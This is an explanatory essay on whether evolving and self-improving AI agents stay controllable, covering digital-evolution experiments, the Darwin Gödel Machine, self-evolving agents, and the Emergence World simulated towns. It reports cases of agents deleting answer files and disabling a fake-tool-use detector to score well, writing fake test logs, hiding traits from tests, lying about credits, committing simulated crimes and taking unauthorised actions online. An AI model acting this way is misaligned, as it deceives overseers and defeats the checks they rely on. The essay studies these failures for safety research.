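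Boudry responds that caution can kill people too. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. He also cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He questions how much weight AI experts' intuitions deserve, since judging whether a machine could have goals of its own also takes knowledge of biology and psychology. He takes more seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which applies only to truly terrible and irreversible risks.

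The principle can't settle the dispute, because even the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so someone still has to work out what each measure costs. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would probably cost little, since few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Central control of all AI model copying would cost much more, because it would end the free sharing of open-weights models.

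*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that people already knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

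### What both sides accept

Both sides believe that agents reproducing and competing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of such competition would produce agents that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry also supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues go further in their main recommendation, which is to make human control over AI reproduction centralised, "absolute and complete".

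Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails because, unlike wolves, they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI might likewise stay fairly docile at first, although selection would gradually remove any docility that made it easier to catch.

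Boudry and Friederich suggest that a highly intelligent escaped system would design its own successors instead of letting them evolve blindly. That would weaken Hendrycks's prediction without making people any safer, since the system would be breeding AI for its own purposes.

### What tighter control costs

Complete control is easiest to defend when developers know what they want, but open-ended systems are useful because they produce things nobody thought to ask for. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this creativity may conflict with control. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, which leads to rapid progress but may also give everyone instructions for making a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share, which prevents some dangerous discoveries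 but probably also many useful ones.

Human evolution shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Natural selection favored reproduction, but it did so by giving our ancestors desires for things such as food and sex. People now use birth control and devote much of their lives to art, justice and friendship. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything worthwhile about humanity comes from this departure from what evolution favored. Safety researchers usually try to prevent the same kind of departure in AI, with good reason, because an agent could depart in a much worse direction.

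People have had mixed results in steering living things. The tame foxes were a success, and breeders chose the parents of every generation. The "killer bees" of the Americas came from an attempt to breed bees that made more honey, but they escaped from their breeders. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads left the pest alone and devastated other wildlife. Nobody controlled the toads' breeding in the wild. These cases fit the view that control over reproduction matters most, though the bees also show that a breeding programme can lose that control.

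Ecoffet and colleagues made few firm recommendations, but they suggested ways to study the trade-off while the stakes are low. Researchers could pause an open-ended system, make several copies, and let each continue with different random numbers. If the copies develop very differently, the system will be hard to steer. Researchers could also challenge a system to discover as many ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is harder than rejecting bad results afterwards, because the system has to avoid dangerous options without testing them first.

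People could also choose which results a system builds on, but they would struggle to keep up if it produced thousands of variants. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a second AI system to predict what people would choose and letting it do most of the selecting. Agents that had learned to exploit the second system's mistakes would then leave more descendants.

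## Whether harmful strategies appear unasked in closed worlds

For decades, evolved programs have exploited mistakes in how people select them, and some have exploited one another, though researchers rarely asked for either. Hendrycks expects competition to produce such behaviour, while Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to weed it out, so it matters how these strategies arose and whether anyone managed to stop them.

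### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, the predecessor of Avida, had no goal set by humans. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray set aside computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions and put in it a single program, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself.

To copy itself, the program finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then allocates a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. The copy becomes a separate program with its own virtual processor.

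Programs in Tierra compete for processor time and memory. The system gives each program a short turn on the real processor. When memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though those that make many errors are deleted sooner. It also occasionally flips a random bit, so some copies differ from their parents.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The original program marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of 1100 flips, the two patterns match, and the program identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80, and its offspring has no copying routine.

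This offspring can't reproduce alone. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another, but it lets them read and run their neighbours' code. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it can find and use one in a nearby host. It also has only a little over half as much code to copy as the host does, which helps it spread when conditions favour small programs. As these parasites crowd out the hosts, many parasites no longer have a host within reach and die off. The hosts then recover and the cycle repeats, as it does with predators and prey.

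Some hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, but then a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could exploit them. Other hosts became what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996) later described this as stealing processors. A hyper-parasite with a second processor can produce two offspring at once.

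Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that relied on one another to pass control along, so they could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Eventually 27-instruction cheaters appeared between these cooperators and captured control as it passed.

Ray never scored the programs, and wrote the first one only to help debug the simulator. Selection favoured programs that were copied, and other programs' code and processors turned out to be useful for this. This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that selfish replication leads to cheating even in very simple systems. But parasitism depended on a rule Ray had set, which allowed programs to run each other's code. Without that rule, the first 45-instruction program would have died without offspring.

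Ray ran all this on a virtual computer, partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in a real computer's own language could become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs are only data to the real machine, so they are no more of a threat than a text file.

### Tests with loopholes

Most digital evolution is closer to breeding than to Tierra, because researchers decide what earns a good score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people in the field. In many of them, programs scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

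One example involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Candidate repairs that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. In one experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the test gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

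Another example comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making a legal move absurdly far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal maps of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Deception has also evolved. In one set of experiments, researchers rewarded small wheeled robots only for finding food and avoiding poison, under conditions where one robot's gain could be another's loss. Red lights marked both food and poison, and the robots could tell them apart only up close. Each robot could switch on a blue light. When robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, some of their competitors evolved to show blue at the poison. Others lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where their rivals couldn't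 see the light. The false signal at the poison is deception in the biological sense that Boudry uses.

The collection can't show how often such cases occur, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions. But they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Researchers tended to notice these gaps. In the GenProg cases, they closed the loopholes by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, and got working repairs.

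### The organisms that stopped copying during a test

One anecdote is relevant to whether breeders can remove a trait they don't want. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Mutations that simply made organisms copy themselves faster would have confused the results, so he tried to eliminate them. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

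Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then started to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, while the normal environment varied them. The organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs, so they looked slow in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now randomly skipped the calculations that earned them extra processor time. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy itself faster than its ancestors. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

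Carlsmith expects agents to deceive testers fairly rarely, because an agent would have to care about what happens after the test. Ofria's organisms cared about nothing, but the test deleted the mutants that showed their speed, so the fast ones that remained were those that happened not to show it. Selecting against a trait can therefore favor hiding it, even in organisms far too simple to plan. Ofria solved the problem by measuring the organisms in the environment where they lived.

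### A circuit that used radio signals

When researchers evolve physical devices instead of simulated ones, the devices can also come to use things in the room. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Layzell connected ten transistors through programmable switches. Software tried different wirings on the real board and bred new ones from those that scored best. Random wirings almost never oscillate, so to get evolution started Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

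Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily themselves. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial, and amplified them. The signals stayed stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well. Some other circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply. After the software set up the same wiring again, they worked with the iron on or off.

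The software had no information about radio waves or soldering irons. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation practically can't produce a new sense like this, because its programmers decide in advance what can affect the agent. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio signals unless someone has simulated them.

That is reassuring about fully simulated creatures, but a simulation can sometimes affect things its designers thought were outside it. GenProg's candidate programs were supposed to sort numbers or produce the right text, and one of them could also delete files. But many of the tricks that Lehman and colleagues collected would be useless outside the simulator. For example, some virtual creatures swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's simplified motion calculations accumulated errors during fast movement.

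### What the Darwin Gödel Machine selects for

More recent systems evolve agents that write software. Müller and colleagues give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of AI moving closer to an ecosystem, but it still selects agents for their scores on tests that people wrote. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested agents on real faults from open-source software (SWE-bench) and exercises in several programming languages (Polyglot). Agents are more likely to become parents if they have higher scores or few offspring so far.

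Each parent reads its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The underlying language model stays the same, so only the tools and procedures around it evolve. The agents can't change how the system chooses parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from about 14% to 31% on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues found false results but no sign of malicious behaviour. When its input became very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a fake test log instead of running the tests. One such log listed six tests, all marked as passed. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read its own fake log and treated it as proof that its code worked. This fault came from the model and could arise without selection.

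The researchers then tried to remove the fault by selecting for agents without it. They added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Software scored each agent on how well it avoided this, up to a maximum of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored 2 after only two rounds of changes without solving the problem. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the software could no longer detect imitated tool use.

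It isn't clear that the agent meant to cheat. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agent, and a comment in its edited code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. The agent may have disabled the detector by accident while tidying the code. A system that selects on the score would favour the change either way. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could see the scoring code, which suggests that some of it was not accidental. They caught this case because the system keeps a record of every change.

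Agents don't have to evolve to cheat. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models, when given realistic tasks to speed up software, tampered with the scoring system and removed features to fake improvements. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in which they could easily edit the tests or write in the expected answers. They found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases of cheating.

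People may get less time for such checks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a job. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that agents in other systems can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. This does not let them choose their own tests, but it does let them change one of the parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed.

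### Agents that become less safe with experience

An agent can also change by keeping notes on its past work, without any copying or selection. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether such notes affect safety. They had agents built on seven language models carry out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Software condensed each task into a short note and gave the agent the three most relevant notes when it faced a new task. The models didn't change. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how many they carried out.

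All seven models became less safe on all three tests. The notes might have had this effect only because they made the input longer, which can make models less reliable, so the researchers also tried replacing them with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the models carried out on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
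|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the change, so it must come from the content of the notes. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that the notes mostly described how to get things done and hardly ever when to stop. For example, a note on how to light something is harmless in one household task but dangerous in another. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, and its safety didn't recover as it gained more experience.

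Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the damage, but they also made agents refuse harmless tasks. A developer could therefore make an agent look safer on this kind of test while making it less useful, which customers might not accept.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any experience to draw on, but only 54.4% after three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs and saving the strategies that worked. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose only to 66.9%.

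Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent after every ten. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, but at some point in the next ten it granted an unreasonable refund request and the customer gave it a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour increased sharply. A safety test at round 50 would have missed this. Sheth and colleagues describe the same problem with agents that keep changing after a test.

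In the tests with harmful requests, these agents became more willing to carry out an aim that the requester supplied. They did not become hostile, and in a sense they became more docile, which fits Boudry and Friederich's warning that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe.

### Scores, rivals and people

Unwanted strategies have appeared without anyone deliberately selecting for them in 80-instruction programs, in circuits and in agents built on large language models, although nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. Developers should expect them wherever a score doesn't exactly match what they want.

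These programs mostly targeted scores and rivals. Tierra's parasites exploited other programs because their world contained nothing else worth exploiting. None of the programs tried to gain power over people, and those without a language model had no representation of people. The cases therefore give little support to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which concerns agents that can foresee being switched off. The hyper-parasites did acquire more processors, but only because programs that did so left more copies.

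The refund case is closer to what people worry about, because there the score came from people. If customers' ratings determine which behaviour an agent repeats, then pleasing or misleading customers can raise its score, just as deleting a file did in GenProg. This can happen without the agent turning against anyone, as long as its score depends on human reactions, as it does for many commercial agents.

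The evidence on breeding is mixed. Ofria and the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine each tried to select against a specific fault, and each got agents that concealed the fault from the test. Both detected the concealment, but their agents were much less capable than they were. Boudry and Friederich's position depends on breeders still being able to detect concealment as agents become more capable.

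### Testing whether docility lasts as ability grows

An experiment could address this by breeding agents for docility at several levels of ability. Researchers would build the agents on language models ranging from weak to strong and give them all the same tools and jobs in a sandbox. During some jobs, an agent would receive an order to stop, or find that it could finish sooner by opening files it had been told to leave alone.

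Each model would need three populations. The researchers would choose parents in the first by the quality of the agents' work alone, and in the second by both work and obedience on a fixed set of tests. In the third, they would choose parents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in one version of their market, to show how much agents change without selection. After 30 generations, about as many as it took to breed tame foxes, the researchers would measure obedience in situations they had not used to choose parents.

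If Boudry and Friederich are right, agents bred for docility should be nearly as obedient in new situations as in the tests, however capable the model. Müller and colleagues' warning about hidden failures suggests that the gap in obedience between tests and new situations will grow as models become more capable. Hendrycks's argument implies that agents selected only for their work will become less obedient than those selected at random. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, stronger models should resist stop orders more often even in the first generation, before any selection.

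Suppose agents built on the weakest and strongest models both obey 99% of stop orders in the tests, but in new situations those built on the weakest obey 98% and those built on the strongest obey 80%. Anyone who looked only at the tests would think breeding had worked equally well for both. A hundred trials of each in new situations would be enough to reveal the difference, but not to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 jobs.

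The hardest part would be keeping the new situations from looking like tests. A weak agent might not notice, but a strong one could recognise a test and behave well until it ended, which would make the strongest models look the most docile. Ofria's final fix suggests that the researchers could reduce this problem by putting the stop orders into the agents' ordinary work and recording what happens there, so that there is no separate test to recognise.

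## Whether behaviour in simulated towns predicts behaviour outside

Smallville's agents spent two days arranging a party. In March and April 2026, the company Emergence AI ran a harsher experiment with five towns of ten agents each, where they could steal, burn down buildings and die. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that one town passed dozens of laws and had no crime, while all the agents in another died within four days.

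Ravi Kokku, the company's co-founder, told the magazine Shaastra that employers will need to know whether their agents are drifting from their goals after six months of work. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the makers consider a simulated town the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. That is true only if agents behave in the town roughly as they would at work.

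### How the towns worked

Each town had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its weather matched New York's, and it carried real news. The agents acted through more than 120 tools. Some tools let an agent walk, vote, write a blog post or hug a neighbour, and others let it punch a neighbour, steal credits or set a building on fire. The agents could search the web, but their fires and thefts affected only the town.

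Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging required credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. If 70% agreed, agents could also change the town's constitution or remove one another.

The five towns had the same starting conditions and the same ten roles, such as explorer, risk researcher and conflict mediator, and differed only in the language model. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but nobody enforced them, and complaints at the police station had no effect.

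### Crimes and survivors

The totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post, also called *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

A town's crime total did not predict whether its agents survived. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all lived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none but neglected to keep themselves alive. In the Grok town, two agents were punching each other within hours of the start, and a third began stealing soon afterwards. But judging by the released logs, the Grok agents seem to have died from running out of energy rather than from attacks.

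Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a "largely stable democratic society". Its agents voted on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to the constitution, though 98% of their votes were in favour, so they may not have debated much. The Claude agents also told the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent that had credits begged for more, claiming to have none. The Gemini town had three such cases and the Grok town four. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times, but the lies show that an agent can avoid every listed crime and still be dishonest.

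### What changed when models shared a town

Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town, but 0.4% in the mixed town. The Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and the GPT-5-mini agents' rate barely changed. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the all-Claude town.

One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three. After a Gemini agent called Flora burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the way an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. In its post, Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

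Kade may have been willing to retaliate all along, though, rather than having learned to. Nobody burned its home in the all-Claude town, so it had no reason to retaliate there. Either way, testing Claude agents only with one another would have missed this behaviour, which matters to any company whose agents will deal with other companies' agents.

The drop in the Grok agents' crime rate is also hard to interpret. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them was the conflict mediator. In later experiments with Grok, the agent in that role committed most of the crimes.

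Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The simplest explanation may be that few agents were left to commit crimes, rather than that the society learned restraint. By one count in the paper, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. Seven of the town's ten agents died, including Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### How much the totals can show

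With only ten agents in a town, one quarrelsome agent can change the result. Each town's totals also come from one representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but the numbers varied. They make no statistical claim about which model is best.

Emergence AI mostly chose small, cheap models because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was probably the most capable of the four models, so some of the difference between towns may reflect ability more than character. Much stronger models have appeared since. Emergence AI was also studying its own platform and had an interest in showing that long simulations reveal things short tests miss, though it released its prompts and logs for others to check.

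A bigger problem is that the researchers wrote crime into the setting. They told agents they could raise their "influence" by asserting dominance over others, for instance by punching them, but also warned that violence was criminal. They instructed the conflict mediator, an agent named Anchor, to "manufacture productive conflict". They described arson as a tool to use only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas, whereas an office assistant doesn't normally have a tool for arson.

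### What happened when someone enforced the rules

In *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested whether enforcement would have helped. The original software wasn't public, so they rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs, with 39 tools. They used only Grok agents because the Grok town had collapsed so violently, but they had to use a newer Grok model. They carried out 79 main runs, each lasting two or three simulated days.

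The researchers first had software check every action and block crimes before they took effect. No crimes occurred in the eight runs that used this method in the first two studies. The software blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. The town in one of these runs still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy.

They then tried punishment. Agents could report crimes, and the offender lost some standing or credits if the report was proven. When agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, they rarely did so, and the towns with punishment had more crime than those without. Over five runs each, there were 267 crimes when proof depended on witnesses, 260 when proof came from a signed record of every action, and 191 with no punishment.

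Agents made more reports when they could do so from anywhere. Under that rule, 92% of reports were proved with the signed record and 42% with witnesses, and there were fewer crimes with the record (118 compared with 154). But punishment didn't reform offenders. Half of the repeat offences came within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor, which was supposed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 punishments, committed 86% of the crimes, and treated being reported as more of that conflict. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

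In a final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's checks. When the researchers made that organisation cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and got innocent agents punished on 55 false reports. Neither happened when each organisation checked the others' actions for itself.

Having software block every crime tool succeeds almost by definition, because no crimes are left to count. This works only for harms that someone has thought to block. In one run, agents that had used up their permitted quota of intimidation moved on to punching. Such checks also cannot detect whether an ordinary message is a lie. Two of the three researchers had designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing, although they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

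The study also shows how much chance matters. Its first three runs without enforcement had identical rules, but the number of crimes ranged from none to 33. A single run of each town in *Emergence World* therefore can't establish how much more crime one model commits than another.

### Whether the agents were playing a part

Séb Krier and other critics argue that language models in experiments like these continue the story they are placed in. This follows from how companies train them. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) explains that a model learning to continue texts also learns to imitate whoever wrote them. Further training then teaches it to play one character nearly all the time, usually a friendly assistant.

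To continue a story well, a model has to represent what its characters want. In an example from Anthropic, a model is completing a story about David, who is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference, which it can do without wanting a job or wishing anyone ill. On this view, a model given a town, a grudge and an arson tool likewise writes the next scene of a crime story.

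Several results fit this explanation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the original logs that crime had brought the offenders nothing of value. When they added rewards for crime in their own town and then switched off one of them, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If agents had been pursuing instrumental goals such as staying alive, crime should have followed the rewards more closely. Instead, it followed the role that called for conflict. They call the crimes "moves in a game".

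But the story can't explain everything, because all five towns received the same one. The Claude agents had the same roles and arson tool as the others, but they spent their time passing laws. The model matters even for Anchor, which ran on Gemini in the mixed town and committed only three crimes there. Models differ in how readily they will play a criminal when a situation suggests the part, and it is useful to know how readily a given model will.

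An agent that is playing a part can still do harm. If an agent with access to a bank account plays a thief, the account's owner loses the money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in a test, but they attacked a real company. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes another case that summer, in which agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that an artificial scenario can show that a dangerous behaviour is possible, even if the scenario bears little resemblance to ordinary use.

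It is much easier to show that agents can behave badly than to show how often they will. If bad behaviour depends on the story in the simulation, it should appear where real work resembles that story and be rare elsewhere. Most employers won't tell an agent to manufacture conflict, but some may tell one to negotiate ruthlessly or beat a rival by any means, which is fairly similar. An agent's owner also doesn't control what other people's agents say to it, so a hostile exchange could create a similar story without anyone intending it.

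Brad Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) that an agent acting out a villain could do serious harm even if it is erratic. Models can be very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, while being poor at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. Such a model might carry out a dangerous attack as part of a bid for power that had no chance of succeeding. An agent playing a part has no reason to wait for good odds, as a calculating agent would in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from calculating agents.

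### How pressure changes conduct

The crime tools in the towns came with a warning that they were illegal, but harmful actions at work are often less obvious. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when they have a dangerous shortcut and a reason to take it.

Researchers gave models 5,874 tasks in which an agent could use either a safe tool or a harmful one to finish a job. The tasks involved hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems copying themselves, but the tools were simulated. The researchers told the agent that both tools would achieve the same result and warned it about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of money or computing power, a threat to the agent, or the promise of more autonomy.

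Every model that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the harmful tool more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 79%. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name, but 59.3% of the time when it had a harmless one. For example, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warnings stayed the same.

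These rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The safe tool never worked, so an agent could finish only by using the harmful one. The test therefore measured whether agents would break a rule rather than fail. Real jobs usually offer a third choice, such as asking a person for help. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better.

Still, the effect of tool names is a reason to be cautious about the Claude town's clean record. Claude Sonnet 4, a predecessor of the model in that town, was one of the two models most sensitive to the names of the harmful tools. Agents that avoid a tool labelled as criminal may not avoid an ordinary command that does the same damage. The Claude agents' confirmed misconduct in the town was lying, which needed no special tool, so the agents saw no warning when they chose to lie.

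In an article from her institute, UMIACS at the University of Maryland, *PropensityBench* researcher Furong Huang compared current AI to a child playing with a toy gun in a disturbing way. The child does no harm now, but might after growing up and getting a real weapon. Most children who play with toy guns never shoot anyone, so the comparison illustrates the worry but doesn't settle whether the behaviour carries over from play to real life.

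### When a model recognises a test

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses this case to argue that testers should allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances. The car had no wishes or understanding, and an AI system wouldn't need them either to behave differently when it detected a test. Ofria's digital organisms did this too when they stopped copying themselves in his test environment.

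Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, that dangerous models misbehave in 80% of the tests they don't recognise, and that safe models always pass. If no model can recognise a test, a model that passes has about a 17% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise 90% of tests and behave well in all of those, a model that passes has about a 48% chance of being dangerous, which is barely lower than the 50% chance before the test.

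Bad conduct also becomes weaker evidence if a model takes its surroundings for a game, because it may do things there that it would refuse to do elsewhere. Plenty of gentle people shoot strangers in video games because they know that nobody gets hurt. The agents in the towns had good reason to think this way, since their instructions began with the statement that they lived in "Emergence World, an agent civilization". Emergence AI reports that Mira started treating the human operators as experimental subjects, posting messages on the town billboard to see whether they could influence people's perceptions.

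Test recognition is becoming a larger problem as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that its models might act differently if they recognised a test, and it found signs of this in some runs. By late 2026, the best models were sometimes reasoning about how developers would train or score them, and changing their behaviour as a result. The change is not always for the worse. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 choosing to act honestly because it worried that being rewarded for cheating would spoil its future training. The essay also describes Claude Fable 5.2 working out that an answer key was probably wrong, and that an honest answer would therefore score worse than the key's.

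A model may also behave well in tests without hiding any harmful aims. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) points out that such aims could first appear after release and then spread from one agent to another. The towns have an advantage here over shorter tests, which give agents less time to influence one another and could have missed Kade's first crime, on the tenth day.

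### What a matched trial would look like

Researchers could settle much of this question by giving the same agents the same jobs in simulated and real settings. Suppose the job is to manage an office's supply budget alongside other agents. In the simulated version, software plays the suppliers and the money is imaginary. The real version uses actual suppliers and a small amount of actual money, and a person can reverse each payment. Researchers would keep the model, instructions, memory and tools identical, and would randomly assign jobs to the two settings.

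The researchers would count how often agents took money without permission, lied about their balance or deleted another agent's files. Some jobs should go smoothly, and others should put the agents under pressure but leave them a safe way out, such as asking for more time. If agents misbehaved about equally often in the simulation and in real work, simulated towns would predict behaviour well in jobs of that kind. If every model misbehaved three times as often in the simulation, developers could correct for the difference. But if the best-behaved model in the simulation was one of the worst in real work, the towns could mislead anyone choosing between models.

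Such a trial would need more than the four models in *Emergence World*, because two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. It would also need many runs of each model, because crime varied widely between towns with identical rules.

Some real-world tests that could be compared with simulations already exist. For more than a year, the AI Digest's AI Village project has given agents from several developers real-world goals, a shared chat and internet access. *Agents of Chaos* tested agents in a live laboratory with real email accounts, chat and files. Other researchers could build a simulated copy of either setting and compare the results.

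Anthropic has tried something similar in reverse, replaying the British incident with different models. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the model involved in the incident began the attack in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. The first model's simulated conduct matched its real conduct, but the researchers had chosen a situation they knew had led to an attack, which made agreement likely. There is no real-world record to compare with the newer models' results, and some of those models may have behaved well because they recognised the replay. A fairer test would run the simulation first and publish a prediction before the agents start real work.

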